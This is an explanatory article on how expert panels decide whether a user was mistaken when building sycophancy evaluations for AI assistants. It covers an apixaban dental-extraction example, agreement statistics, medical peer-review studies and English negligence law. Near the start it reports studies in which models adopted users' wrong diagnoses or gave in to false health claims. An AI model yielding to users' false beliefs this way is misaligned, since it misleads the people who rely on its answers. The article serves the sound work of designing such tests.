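# Expert panels and disputed cases in evaluations of AI assistants

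## When experts must decide whether a user was wrong

A pushback evaluation tests whether an AI assistant corrects or questions users who are mistaken and leaves alone those who are not. Researchers run these tests because assistants built on large language models tend to go along with users, a tendency called sycophancy. In a typical test case, a user states a belief or announces a plan, the assistant replies, and a person or a second model scores the reply.

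Scorers can't mark an assistant's reply until someone has decided whether the user was wrong, because disagreeing counts as a success if he was and as a failure if he was right. Scorers compare the assistant's behavior with this decision, which is called the reference label. An assistant that contradicted everyone would get full marks on a test in which every user is wrong.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient press a diagnosis on nine models across 1,391 cases without adding new symptoms. The patient's diagnosis was sometimes correct but more often wrong, and the wrong ones ranged from a close competitor of the correct diagnosis to a disease that does not exist. On average, the models adopted a wrong diagnosis as their leading one 23.2% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close competitor in 10.7% and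 15.7% of conversations, respectively. These figures all depend on knowing the correct diagnosis, which the team took from existing collections of exam questions and case reports. Correcting people too readily can also do harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of the assumptions behind users' questions makes a system worse at answering questions in general.

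Deciding whether a user was wrong is easy when the case involves an invented disease but harder for many real plans, so test makers turn to experts. The experts sometimes give different answers when they judge a case separately, which makes it a disputed case. The experts who label a case are its panel, and adjudication is any procedure that turns their differing judgments into one recorded decision.

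### A man on apixaban

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he takes apixaban and will stop it for three days before a dentist removes one of his teeth. He asks for messages reminding him to stop. Apixaban (brand name Eliquis) is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. People take it to prevent strokes or to treat and prevent clots in the legs and lungs. They usually take it twice a day, so he would miss about six doses. Stopping it makes prolonged bleeding from the tooth socket less likely but a dangerous clot more likely.

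*Management of Dental Patients Taking Anticoagulants or Antiplatelet Drugs* (2022), guidance for dentists from the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), covers this situation. It lists a simple extraction of one to three teeth among the procedures with a low risk of bleeding complications, and recommends going ahead without interrupting the drug. For riskier work, such as a complex extraction or the removal of more than three teeth at once, it recommends missing that morning's apixaban. The online edition carries the same recommendations and notes that its advice never involves missing more than a single dose. The American Dental Association's review, *Oral Anticoagulant and Antiplatelet Medications and Dental Procedures*, last updated in September 2022, gives similar advice. It recommends no change for most patients. For those at higher risk of bleeding, it lists a few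 options to consider on a physician's advice, with the longest interruption being 24 to 48 hours.

So the three-day plan lies outside both sets of dental advice. The American drug label makes this slightly less clear. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, whose current version dates from April 2025, tells prescribers to stop the drug at least 24 hours before a procedure with a low bleeding risk and at least 48 hours before one with a moderate or high risk. Because these are minimums, an expert who worked from that passage alone could not call three days a breach of it, although the same document begins with a boxed warning that stopping too early raises the risk of clots.

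The dental recommendations are also weaker than they look. SDCEP grades both "conditional", on evidence of very low certainty. It uses that grade when the options are finely balanced and most patients, but not all, would probably choose the recommended one. Findings on patients who kept taking the newer anticoagulants, which include apixaban, are mixed. *Continuous use of direct oral anticoagulants*, a prospective cohort study, found signs of less bleeding than on warfarin, the older standard drug, and suggests continuing through both simple and surgical extractions. *Oral anticoagulant periprocedural management*, a national survey, found three times the risk of bleeding among patients who continued the newer drugs as among those who continued the older ones. Dentists disagree about whether to continue the drug or interrupt it briefly, but hardly anyone in these sources argues for stopping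 it for three days.

Even so, SDCEP leaves much to the dentist, who must judge whether the extraction will be simple and whether kidney disease, liver disease or another medicine adds to the bleeding risk. Some patients, including those who have coronary stents or have had a clot in a leg or lung in the past three months, should not interrupt the drug without written instructions from their cardiologist. The man's message includes none of these facts, nor whether a doctor told him to stop. Most dentists would object to his plan, but a careful one might want one or two more facts before marking it "user mistaken".

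### Four questions in one

If the organizers of a panel ask only whether the user was wrong, the experts may well answer different questions without noticing, because the question can be read in at least four ways.

One question is whether the user's belief is false. He never states it outright, so the panel has to infer it. He might believe that apixaban makes bleeding after an extraction more likely, which is probably true, or that patients have to stop apixaban for three days before an extraction, which is false according to the dental guidance. An expert's label depends on which belief they have in mind. Writing the belief down before asking anyone to rate it is an effective remedy.

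Whether the plan falls below professional standards is a separate question, since a user can be right about bleeding and still make a bad plan. A sound plan can also accompany a false belief. For example, a user may wrongly think that apixaban blocks vitamin K, as warfarin does (it blocks a clotting protein, factor Xa), but plan to take his tablets exactly as his dentist advised. Circumstances outside the message can also change the verdict, such as whether a specialist ordered a three-day stop for that particular patient or the patient decided on it himself. A smaller departure would make the case properly disputed. If the man meant to skip only the morning dose before his single simple extraction, SDCEP would advise him to take it, whereas under the FDA's text he would have stopped the day before, so two sensible experts could disagree.

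The panel must also decide whether the assistant should have corrected him, which depends on the stakes and on what the assistant could have known at the time. The mistake about vitamin K is harmless, and many experts would let it pass. The three-day stop could lead to a stroke, and the reminders would help him follow the plan, so it seems the assistant should have challenged it or at least asked about it, even if his cardiologist turns out to have ordered the stop. A panel could therefore consistently answer "can't tell" on whether the plan was wrong and "yes" on whether the assistant should have corrected him.

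The last question is whether the assistant's answer was acceptable. Suppose the assistant writes the reminders and adds a line telling the user to check with his prescriber. One expert may find that sufficient, while another objects that he will act on the reminders and skim the rest, even if both are quite sure that he was mistaken. Experts who disagree about the plan itself could still accept a reply that withholds the reminders until he has asked his prescriber. The user and the assistant can also both be wrong, as when the assistant opposes a bad plan for a bad reason, such as the claim that apixaban has no effect on bleeding.

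Published datasets differ in which of these questions they address. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used a language model to extract the false or harmful assumptions that physicians were steering patients away from in their replies, and collected 1,875 of them across 1,103 questions. This dataset comes closest to addressing the question about correction, as one doctor answered it in practice, because it leaves out any false assumption that the doctor chose not to correct.

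Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, asked cancer physicians to confirm that each machine-written patient question contained a false assumption, and that the correction supplied with it was medically sound and addressed that assumption. The physicians kept 585 of 888 candidates. They rejected some because the correction said that surgery was not the only option, which was true in general but no longer useful to a patient already undergoing surgery that doctors had decided on. They rejected others because the question left out information needed for a verdict, such as the patient's age. The case of the man on apixaban has the same gap, since it doesn't explain why he was prescribed the drug.

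### From separate ratings to a recorded label

Panels usually begin by having each expert read the same case and answer the same question on the same form, without seeing the others' answers. Agreement can be measured reliably only at this stage, because experts' ratings are no longer independent once they have talked. Including "not enough information" as an option on the form keeps experts from making different guesses about missing facts.

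Next, the organizers look for disagreement. With yes-or-no answers, they can flag every case that isn't unanimous. With ratings on a scale, they need a threshold, since a 2 against an 8 is a dispute but a 6 against a 7 hardly is. The flagged cases go to adjudication, which may mean a discussion, another anonymous round, an extra expert or a vote. A vote on the apixaban case would need a rule for ties. Finally, someone records the label, ideally with the original ratings, the exact question and the procedure, because "user mistaken" is a panel's decision and looks the same whether the experts were unanimous or split three to two.

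How experts' ratings are combined can change the labels substantially. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students rate each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. The students judged the answers and were not asked whether the patient was mistaken. One item was whether the answer used the evidence in the patient's record. By majority vote, 88.3% of the answers did. Applied to the same ratings, a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability and weights the ratings accordingly put the share at 72.8%. The number of answers labeled as contradicted by the record rose from 101 to 393.

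Published pushback evaluations often use a much shorter sequence. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) started with 500 health questions and reference answers drawn from websites of the US National Institutes of Health. A language model wrote a plausible false claim contradicting each answer, and a licensed physician checked the claims. The team replaced seven entries. One was a duplicate and some came from faulty source records, but in at least one, the supposedly false claim that red meat is a dietary source of iron was medically supported. If that entry had stayed in, assistants would have lost marks for correctly agreeing with the user.

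The team then ran 1.2 million trials on five models, with users who posed as laypeople, nurses, medical students or physicians. Models gave in to the false claim in 6.99% of trials when they had first answered correctly, and in 2.53% when the claim came with the opening question. A language model scored the replies. To check its scoring, the first author and a licensed physician separately labelled about 480 replies and then reconciled their differences. The language model's verdicts matched the reconciled labels with a kappa of 0.866, which is high, but this doesn't measure how often the two people had agreed with each other. The kappa also covers only the assistants' answers. To check whether the users' claims were false, Ping and colleagues describe using one physician, so experts had no opportunity to disagree.

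Manoranjan and colleagues also relied on a single checker, a co-author who is an emergency physician. He or she reviewed 350 cases and found seven in which a supposedly unrelated disease was closer to the truth than intended. One checker may be enough for textbook facts but would be a weak check on the apixaban plan. A few bad entries could have a disproportionate effect, because in the trials of Ping and colleagues the rate of giving in varied more from question to question than from model to model.

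### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, one person sorted real user questions by whether they rested on a true or a false assumption until 100 had a label. A second person then labelled the same 100, and the two agreed on 85%. The first person had skipped questions they could not label, for example because they lacked specialist knowledge, so the 100 probably excluded the hardest ones.

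The weakness of percent agreement is that people agree by luck. Two experts who both say "mistaken" nearly every time will match nearly every time, whether or not they have read the cases. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two experts might agree on 80 of 100 cases, with each calling the user mistaken in 50. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "mistaken" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would say "not mistaken" in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If they still agreed on 80 cases but each called the user mistaken in only 20, chance agreement would rise to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa would fall to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

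| Times each expert says "mistaken" | Both say "mistaken" | Both say "not mistaken" | Experts split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 100 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.375 |

The fall is partly a quirk of the formula, but it also reflects a real difference between the two sets. When one expert calls a user mistaken, the other agrees in 10 of 20 cases in the lopsided set, compared with 40 of 50 in the balanced set. Most of the agreement in the lopsided set comes from users whom neither expert considered mistaken.

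The ratings that Soni and Demner-Fushman collected show this effect. Pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used the evidence and only 58.1% of the time on whether it answered the patient's question. Yet a version of kappa for more than two raters was lower for the first item (0.222) than for the second (0.347), because kappa corrects for chance agreement. On evidence, 82.6% of all ratings were "yes", so chance agreement was about 70%. Ratings on answering the question were more evenly spread, and chance agreement was about 36%.

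Pushback evaluations are prone to this problem because test makers often write cases in which nearly every user is wrong. If two experts each judge 95 of 100 users to be mistaken, and their five exceptions don't overlap, they agree on 90 cases but have a kappa slightly below zero. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the counts, and comparing kappas from two test sets with different shares of mistaken users can be badly misleading.

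Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Its advantage is that it works with any number of experts, allows for cases that some experts skipped, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. Suppose a panel rates plans from 1 to 9 for how far they fall short of professional standards. The ratings vary partly because the plans differ and partly because experts are harsh, lenient or inconsistent. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the plans, so if those differences account for three quarters of it, the ICC is 0.75. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of cases. If all the plans are similarly bad, it can be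 low even when the experts are careful. It also depends on whether it describes one expert's ratings or the average of several experts' ratings. Under the usual assumptions, an ICC of 0.5 for a single expert corresponds to 0.75 for the average of three. Reporting the higher number without saying which it is makes the individual experts look more consistent than they were.

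## How often doctors agree that another doctor made a mistake

Hospitals have long asked doctors to read a patient's record and say whether a colleague treated the patient properly. This resembles judging the man's plan to stop apixaban, because the reviewer works from a written account and compares a decision with a professional standard that may leave room for choice. If anything, the reviewer's job is easier, because a hospital record normally includes the test results, other medicines and past illnesses that the man left out of his message.

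Reviewers often disagree. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, cite a meta-analysis with an average kappa of 0.31 and a systematic review with kappas from 0.32 to 0.70.

### Reviews of ordinary care

Many of these studies use structured implicit review, in which reviewers follow a form as they go through the record but reach their verdict by judgment rather than by a checklist.

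*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) reports a trial of this method on the records of 313 frail older adults at eight sites. Two reviewers read each of 180 charts. Some pairs were geriatricians (doctors who specialize in old age), some were nurse practitioners, and some were one of each. They judged how the patient fared (outcomes) and how well staff managed the patient's care (process). Five of the outcome measures but none of the process measures had a reliability above 0.40, which the researchers considered fair to good.

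The lower figures are the relevant ones here, because whether a user's plan is sound is a question about process. The researchers traced the low agreement to three causes: reviewers could barely tell well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and doctors' ratings differed systematically from nurse practitioners'. *Health Care Quality*, a bulletin from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a similar gap between nurses and physicians who read the same records. The two groups agreed fairly or moderately well about complications but little better than chance about quality of care. A panel of dentists and cardiologists might also split by profession, and its label would then depend partly on how many of each the organizers had recruited.

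Reviewers may agree more when the medical evidence is stronger. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Profiling Quality of Care*. Twelve reviewers carried out 496 reviews of 70 patient records from clinics and hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.46 for a single review of care for either diabetes or hypertension, which both have well-developed evidence. Among conditions with less evidence, it was 0.26 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, and 0.16 for a mixed group of acute illnesses.

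The variance breakdown in *Profiling quality of care* helps explain the gap. Reviewers rated care from 1 to 6, and the ICC is the share of the total variance in ratings that is due to differences between patients.

| Condition | Variance from differences between patients | Variance from harsh or lenient reviewers | Remaining noise | ICC, single review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
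| Diabetes | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| COPD | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Acute illnesses | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.16 |

Ratings of hypertension care were noisier than those of COPD care, and were more reliable only because the quality of hypertension care varied more from patient to patient, or at least reviewers could see more of the variation. If COPD care had varied as much and nothing else had changed, its ICC would have been about 0.47. The same adjustment would raise the ICC for acute illnesses only to about 0.36, so on these estimates, reviewers were also less consistent about acute care.

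Perioperative apixaban seems closer to the second pair of conditions, since SDCEP rated the evidence on it as very low certainty. Reviewers might still agree that a three-day stop is a mistake, because it departs so far from the guidance. A single expert's rating would be weak evidence in a case like the skipped morning dose.

### Preventable deaths and the number of reviewers

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tried to understand what doctors mean when they call a death preventable. Two years earlier, the US Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a trade-press account, 14 internists produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven VA hospitals. They rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly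 preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variability of the ratings and considering how long the patients would have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have survived three months or more in good cognitive health with optimal care.

The fall from 6% to 0.5% reflects both a stricter definition, which excludes patients who would soon have died anyway, and a correction for disagreement among reviewers. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others did not.

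Disagreement among reviewers can inflate a count of rare events. Suppose each of 100 deaths has a 10% chance of looking preventable to any given reviewer. With one reviewer per death, about ten deaths will be counted as preventable. With a majority vote, the count falls to about three with three reviewers and about one with five. But if the organizers count every death that at least one of five reviewers considered preventable, they will report about 41. Adding reviewers can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the decision rule.

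*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) corrected for disagreement between reviewers separately from the question of survival. It reanalyzed the VA reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. In both sets, about 9% of individual reviews called the death probably or definitely preventable. That share fell below 1% when the paper estimated an average reviewer's judgment, with the noise from disagreement removed.

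The reliability of a single review was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. At 0.25, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate, it takes the average of 12 independent reviews to reach 0.8. The same formula gives these values for smaller panels:

| Independent reviews averaged | Reliability if a single review has 0.25 | Reliability if a single review has 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
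| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

A panel of three, a convenient size for test makers, would reach only 0.50 on cases this hard. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers work separately. Later experiments tested whether discussion between them helps.

The corrected figure of less than 1% counts only deaths judged to have had a greater than 50% chance of being preventable, so it can understate how many deaths better care would have prevented. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, give the example of 100 deaths, each with a 20% chance of having been preventable. Better care would have saved about 20 of these patients, but the 50% threshold excludes them all. In the reviews that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analyzed, the average estimate of preventability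 was 12.4% in the American data and 17.5% in the British. They warn against treating such numbers as real probabilities, since nobody has shown that reviewers can do more than put cases in a rough order.

In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001), Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine report, objects that only 62 of the 111 deaths in the VA study had more than one review and only 29 had more than two. He adds that 6% of 111 is just seven patients, and that a patient's poor prognosis doesn't excuse an error. These are good reasons to distrust 0.5% as a national estimate. They are weaker objections to the finding that reviewers disagree, because every death in the British data had at least two reviews, most had three or more, and the reliability was nearly the same as in the VA study.

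In *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (Patient Safety Alert, 2001), Hayward said that most of the problems in the study involved difficult decisions about very sick patients and that few were outright blunders. He thought many of the "errors" were differences of opinion.

### Whether rarity explains the low figures

These statistics may understate how much reviewers agree, because reviewers seldom find serious errors and kappa is lower when most verdicts are the same. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated the preventability of each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100, and 80% of the ratings were zero.

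A large English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), makes it possible to test the objection. Experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths and judged 3.6% avoidable. Two doctors reviewed each death in a random sample of 486, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.45. If each judged 3.6% of the sample avoidable, they would have agreed on about 93% of the deaths by chance, and a kappa of 0.45 means they agreed on about 96%. If they had each judged half the deaths avoidable, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.92.

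So rarity does lower kappa a great deal. But the same figures imply that when one doctor called a death avoidable, the other agreed only about 47% of the time. The reported confidence interval for kappa allows anything from about 27% to 67%. This rate of agreement is more relevant to someone accused of a mistake, or to an assistant scored on whether it objected to one.

Rare verdicts can't explain low agreement when ratings are well spread out. The reviewers in *Profiling quality of care* used the entire scale for every condition, and their average ratings were close to the middle, yet the intraclass correlation for acute illness was 0.16.

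In a study by Strahl and colleagues, 19 trained doctors graded 20 German reports assessing whether people were fit to work. On whether a report applied accepted medical knowledge, agreement was 88.6%, but Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly raters rank the reports, was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presumably most reports received the same grade, which left little to rank. On whether a report used the standard cover and back pages, agreement was slightly lower, at 82.5%, but W was 0.89. On the overall question of whether the report's reasoning held together, both measures were low, with 47.3% agreement and a W of 0.39, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain that result.

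### Agreement on diagnosis

Doctors often agree more about a patient's diagnosis than about a colleague's conduct, but their agreement drops sharply in borderline cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart.

The pathologists matched their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancers still confined to the milk ducts), but for only 53% of benign samples with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer).

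Some of the apparent disagreement between experts on a panel may come from individual experts judging the same case differently from day to day. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues could not separate this inconsistency from real differences of opinion in the reviews of deaths, because no reviewer had read the same record twice. Panel organizers can check for it with little extra work by repeating a few cases in each expert's set without telling them.

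Psychiatrists have no tissue to examine, and their agreement varies just as widely. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its manual of mental disorders, researchers ran field trials of test-retest reliability, or how consistently repeated assessments of the same patient lead to the same diagnosis. Seemüller (2013), in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, lists kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. For major depression, kappa was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable". This is close to the reliability of a single review of a preventable death, but the comparison is rough because both figures depend on the mix of patients.

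### What reviewers know about the outcome

Reviewers of hospital deaths know that the patient died, and this can change how they judge the care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 21 anesthesia cases in which the patient was injured. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care. According to AHRQ's summary, the reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge the same care substandard when the outcome was severe.

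This is outcome bias. The care in each pair was the same and the researchers had chosen plausible outcomes, so the injury alone seems unlikely to justify such a large shift. A bad outcome can sometimes be evidence, though, because it may point to a risk that the record omits.

Outcome bias can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If all the experts learn that one user had a stroke and another recovered, they will tend to judge the first user's plan more harshly, and their ratings will agree more for a reason unrelated to the plans. This may have affected *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), in which 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 mishap reports and judged whether the care was appropriate. They agreed more than expected by chance, with a very small p-value, but a small p-value doesn't show that agreement was high.

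A panel should therefore judge the apixaban plan without learning whether the man later bled or had a stroke. Every expert needs his message and the same facts about his health, chosen by the organizers. If the organizers also want to know how much harm the plan caused, they can reveal the outcome after collecting the first ratings and ask that question separately.

Case summaries can reveal opinions as well as outcomes. Kobewka and colleagues sensibly had staff prepare summaries that contained no judgments about whether care was appropriate, but the summaries described everything the staff thought could have gone better, which may have steered the reviewers toward finding fault. In a pushback evaluation, a note that the plan conflicts with a guideline would have much the same effect. If the guideline is relevant, it's better to supply the passage and let the experts decide whether it applies.

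The purpose of the study can also influence reviewers. Leape suspected that some of the VA reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors were less common than the headlines claimed. Panel members who know that organizers are looking for sycophancy could have the opposite bias and judge more users to be mistaken. Organizers can reduce this risk by including plenty of sound plans and not revealing how many.

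### Consistent verdicts that may still be wrong

A panel's judgments can be reliable, meaning repeatable, without being valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a panel that always calls interrupted anticoagulation a mistake would be perfectly reliable, but it would be wrong about every patient whose cardiologist had a good reason to order the interruption.

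In *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022) studied the Veterans Health Administration, where hospital committees review clinicians' care. A committee assigns a case to Level 2 if the most experienced and competent clinicians might have managed it differently, and to Level 3 if they would have. Across 136 facilities in 2019, the share of reviews assigned to Level 2 or 3 ranged from 3.5% to nearly 70%.

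The best predictor of a facility's share was its share the year before, which accounted for about 35% of the variation (a correlation of 0.59). Ryder and colleagues also compared the findings with six measures of quality, including death rates, preventable complications and adherence to recommended care. Five showed no significant relationship. On the sixth, a measure of inpatient care, facilities with more critical reviews unexpectedly scored slightly better, but the correlation was weak (0.20). With six comparisons, one result like that could easily be due to chance.

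Ryder and colleagues suggest that some committees may habitually criticize more than others. Another possible explanation is that facilities differed in which cases they sent to the committee, since reviews per 100,000 patient encounters ranged from 39 to 1,094. A facility that referred only its most worrying cases would have a high share of critical findings every year, even if its committee was fair. The quality measures also describe whole facilities, while the reviews concern individual clinicians. The study is therefore weak evidence that particular verdicts were wrong, but it does show that a committee's findings can be stable from year to year and still be a poor guide to quality.

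Other reviews have done better. In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, two pediatric emergency physicians scored the care of 178 children at four rural emergency departments. Their scores were associated with the frequency of medication errors, which the researchers measured separately. This supports the validity of the scores, although the physicians may have noticed some of the same errors in the charts.

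Panel organizers can look for similar outside evidence. They could include cases with well-established answers, such as that of the user who thinks apixaban blocks vitamin K, and see whether the experts get them right. They could also give a second panel some of the same disputed cases to see whether the labels depend on the first panel's habits. Two panels with the same training could still share a mistake, so at least some of the second panel's members should come from a different institution or specialty.

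## How the law judges a mistake when experts differ

Courts face a version of the panel's problem when a patient sues a doctor and the two sides' experts disagree. Unlike someone building a dataset, a judge can't drop a case because it is disputed. English judges ask whether responsible doctors would accept the doctor's choice, which is a narrower question than which experts are right.

### When a minority of experts is enough

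This test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle-relaxing drug or physical restraints. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. According to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article from a defence organization for doctors and dentists, the general belief was that restraints could sometimes make a fracture more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

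In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, a case from the 1980s, the House of Lords held that a patient can't win just by finding competent experts who think a doctor's decision was wrong, if equally competent experts think it was reasonable. Showing that an operation turned out to be unnecessary isn't enough either, if the decision to operate was reasonable at the time. This rule guards against the outcome bias that Caplan and colleagues found among anesthesiologists.

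On its own, the Bolam test could protect a bad practice that had a few respectable defenders. The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble when he had a cardiac arrest and suffered catastrophic brain damage. A doctor had negligently failed to come when called. The parties still disputed what she would have done if she had come, and whether it would have been negligent not to intubate him (put a breathing tube into his airway).

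*Bolitho Test*, an account by the law firm Timms Law, reports that five of the eight medical experts said any competent doctor would have intubated the patient by the end of his second episode of breathing difficulty. The other three disagreed. The trial judge found some appeal in the argument that their view was illogical, but he didn't want to substitute his own opinion for a medical one. The House of Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, though a case summary from PolyU, a university in Hong Kong, notes that the Lords expected this to happen only rarely. They found the three experts' position logical, partly because intubation carries its own risks, and the defense won even though most of the experts disagreed with its case.

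A panel of eight could use any of these rules to label a user's plan, and the choice would often change the label:

| Rule for "user mistaken" | All eight reject the plan | Five reject it, three defend it with sound reasons | Five reject it, three defend it by misreading a guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experts would not do this | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| No responsible expert would do this (Bolam) | Mistaken | Not mistaken | Not mistaken |
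| The same, ignoring support that fails logical analysis (Bolitho) | Mistaken | Not mistaken | Mistaken |

The man who plans to stop apixaban for three days would probably be "mistaken" under all three rules. An expert who defended him by treating the FDA's minimum interruption as permission for a longer one might well fail the Bolitho test. If he planned to skip only the morning dose, on which the Scottish guidance and the FDA's text differ, he could be mistaken under some rules but not others, because most experts might reject his plan while some responsible experts accept it.

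German examination law makes a similar distinction for students. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, explains that an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points. Panels could likewise record separately whether a plan is defensible and how good it is.

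The stricter claim, that no responsible expert would approve, is hard to establish with a small panel. If 10% of qualified dentists would accept a plan, a random panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them (0.9⁵), and a panel of eight has a 43% chance. Asking the experts what their colleagues would accept only partly solves this. When researchers surveyed randomly chosen physicians about real malpractice cases, most assumed that other physicians would make the same referral decisions, even when their own decisions were unusual. In each case, at least 65% of the primary care physicians disagreed with one of the expert witnesses. It's safer to ask anyone who calls a plan indefensible, or defends it, to point to guidance or evidence.

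### Telling people about risks

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using the Bolam test to decide what doctors must tell patients, though the test still applies to treatment. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. If they did, the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%. Her obstetrician didn't mention the problem because she believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean section. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy.

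Two experts testified that good practice required a discussion of the risk, and two considered the obstetrician's approach reasonable. Under the Bolam test, the support of the second two was enough to defeat Montgomery's claim in the Scottish courts.

The UK Supreme Court found in her favor. The judges accepted that identifying the risks is a matter for doctors, but held that deciding whether to tell the patient is not, because she is entitled to choose which risks to run, and her reasons may not be medical. They added that doctors may differ about disclosure only because some respect patients' choices more than others do, and saw no reason for the law to defer to such differences. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance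 to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material can't be determined from percentages alone. Exceptions to the duty include emergencies and information that would seriously harm the patient's health.

In the apixaban case, this approach mainly affects whether the assistant should have warned the patient. Almost anyone taking a drug to prevent a stroke would want to know that stopping it for three days raises the risk of one, so the risk is material even if some dentists wouldn't mention it. Clinicians can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on whether a patient would care about it. A panel deciding whether the assistant should have warned him could reasonably include patients, or at least consider what a person in his position would want to know.

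An assistant may also need to mention a risk when the plan is defensible. If the man skips one dose, a panel using the Bolam test might record "not mistaken" and still conclude that the assistant should have explained the trade-off between bleeding and clotting. A user might also understand that trade-off and prefer a small risk of a stroke to heavy bleeding. The experts might dislike his choice, but "user mistaken" wouldn't describe it well unless he is wrong about the size of the risks. The form would need a separate option for an informed choice that the expert wouldn't make.

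The judges also warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information. An assistant that mentioned the stroke risk deep in a page of pharmacology would not have made the man much better informed.

### Limits of the analogy

These tests apply to people who claim a professional skill. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a summary on a site for surveyors, describes Bolam as the widely accepted test for professional negligence in all fields. The man on apixaban is a patient, so it makes no sense to call him negligent for knowing less than a dentist. A panel can still borrow the test's comparison and check whether his plan is within the range that responsible dentists would approve, as long as the label describes the plan and not his competence.

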